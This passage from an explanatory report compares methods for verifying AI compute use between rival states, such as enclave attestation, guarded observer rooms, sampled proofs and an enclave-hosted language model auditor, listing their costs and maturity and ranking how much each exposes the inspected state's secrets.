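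| Proof about an attestation | the chips' keys and the circuit | seconds per report | the parts are in use | whatever the enclave's program checks |
| Observer devices and a guarded room | its own computers, the guards and the optical parts | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% | some parts built, whole system untested | any recorded work, including what a model was used for |
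| Observer devices and proofs | its own devices, the guards and the circuit | about 0.05% of a large fleet for a 13-billion-parameter model | exact rounding unsolved | that sampled answers came from permitted work |
| Language model in an enclave | the chips' keys and the model's judgement | up to 85 minutes per audit in the test | prototype with a simulated enclave | written material such as code |

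The inspected state would rank the same designs differently. Pairing enclaves with sampled proofs exposes it the least, because it can compute the proofs on its own machines and its accelerators already hold its secrets. The guarded room exposes it the most, because its rival's computer reads the actual data and the state's only protection is controlling what leaves the room.
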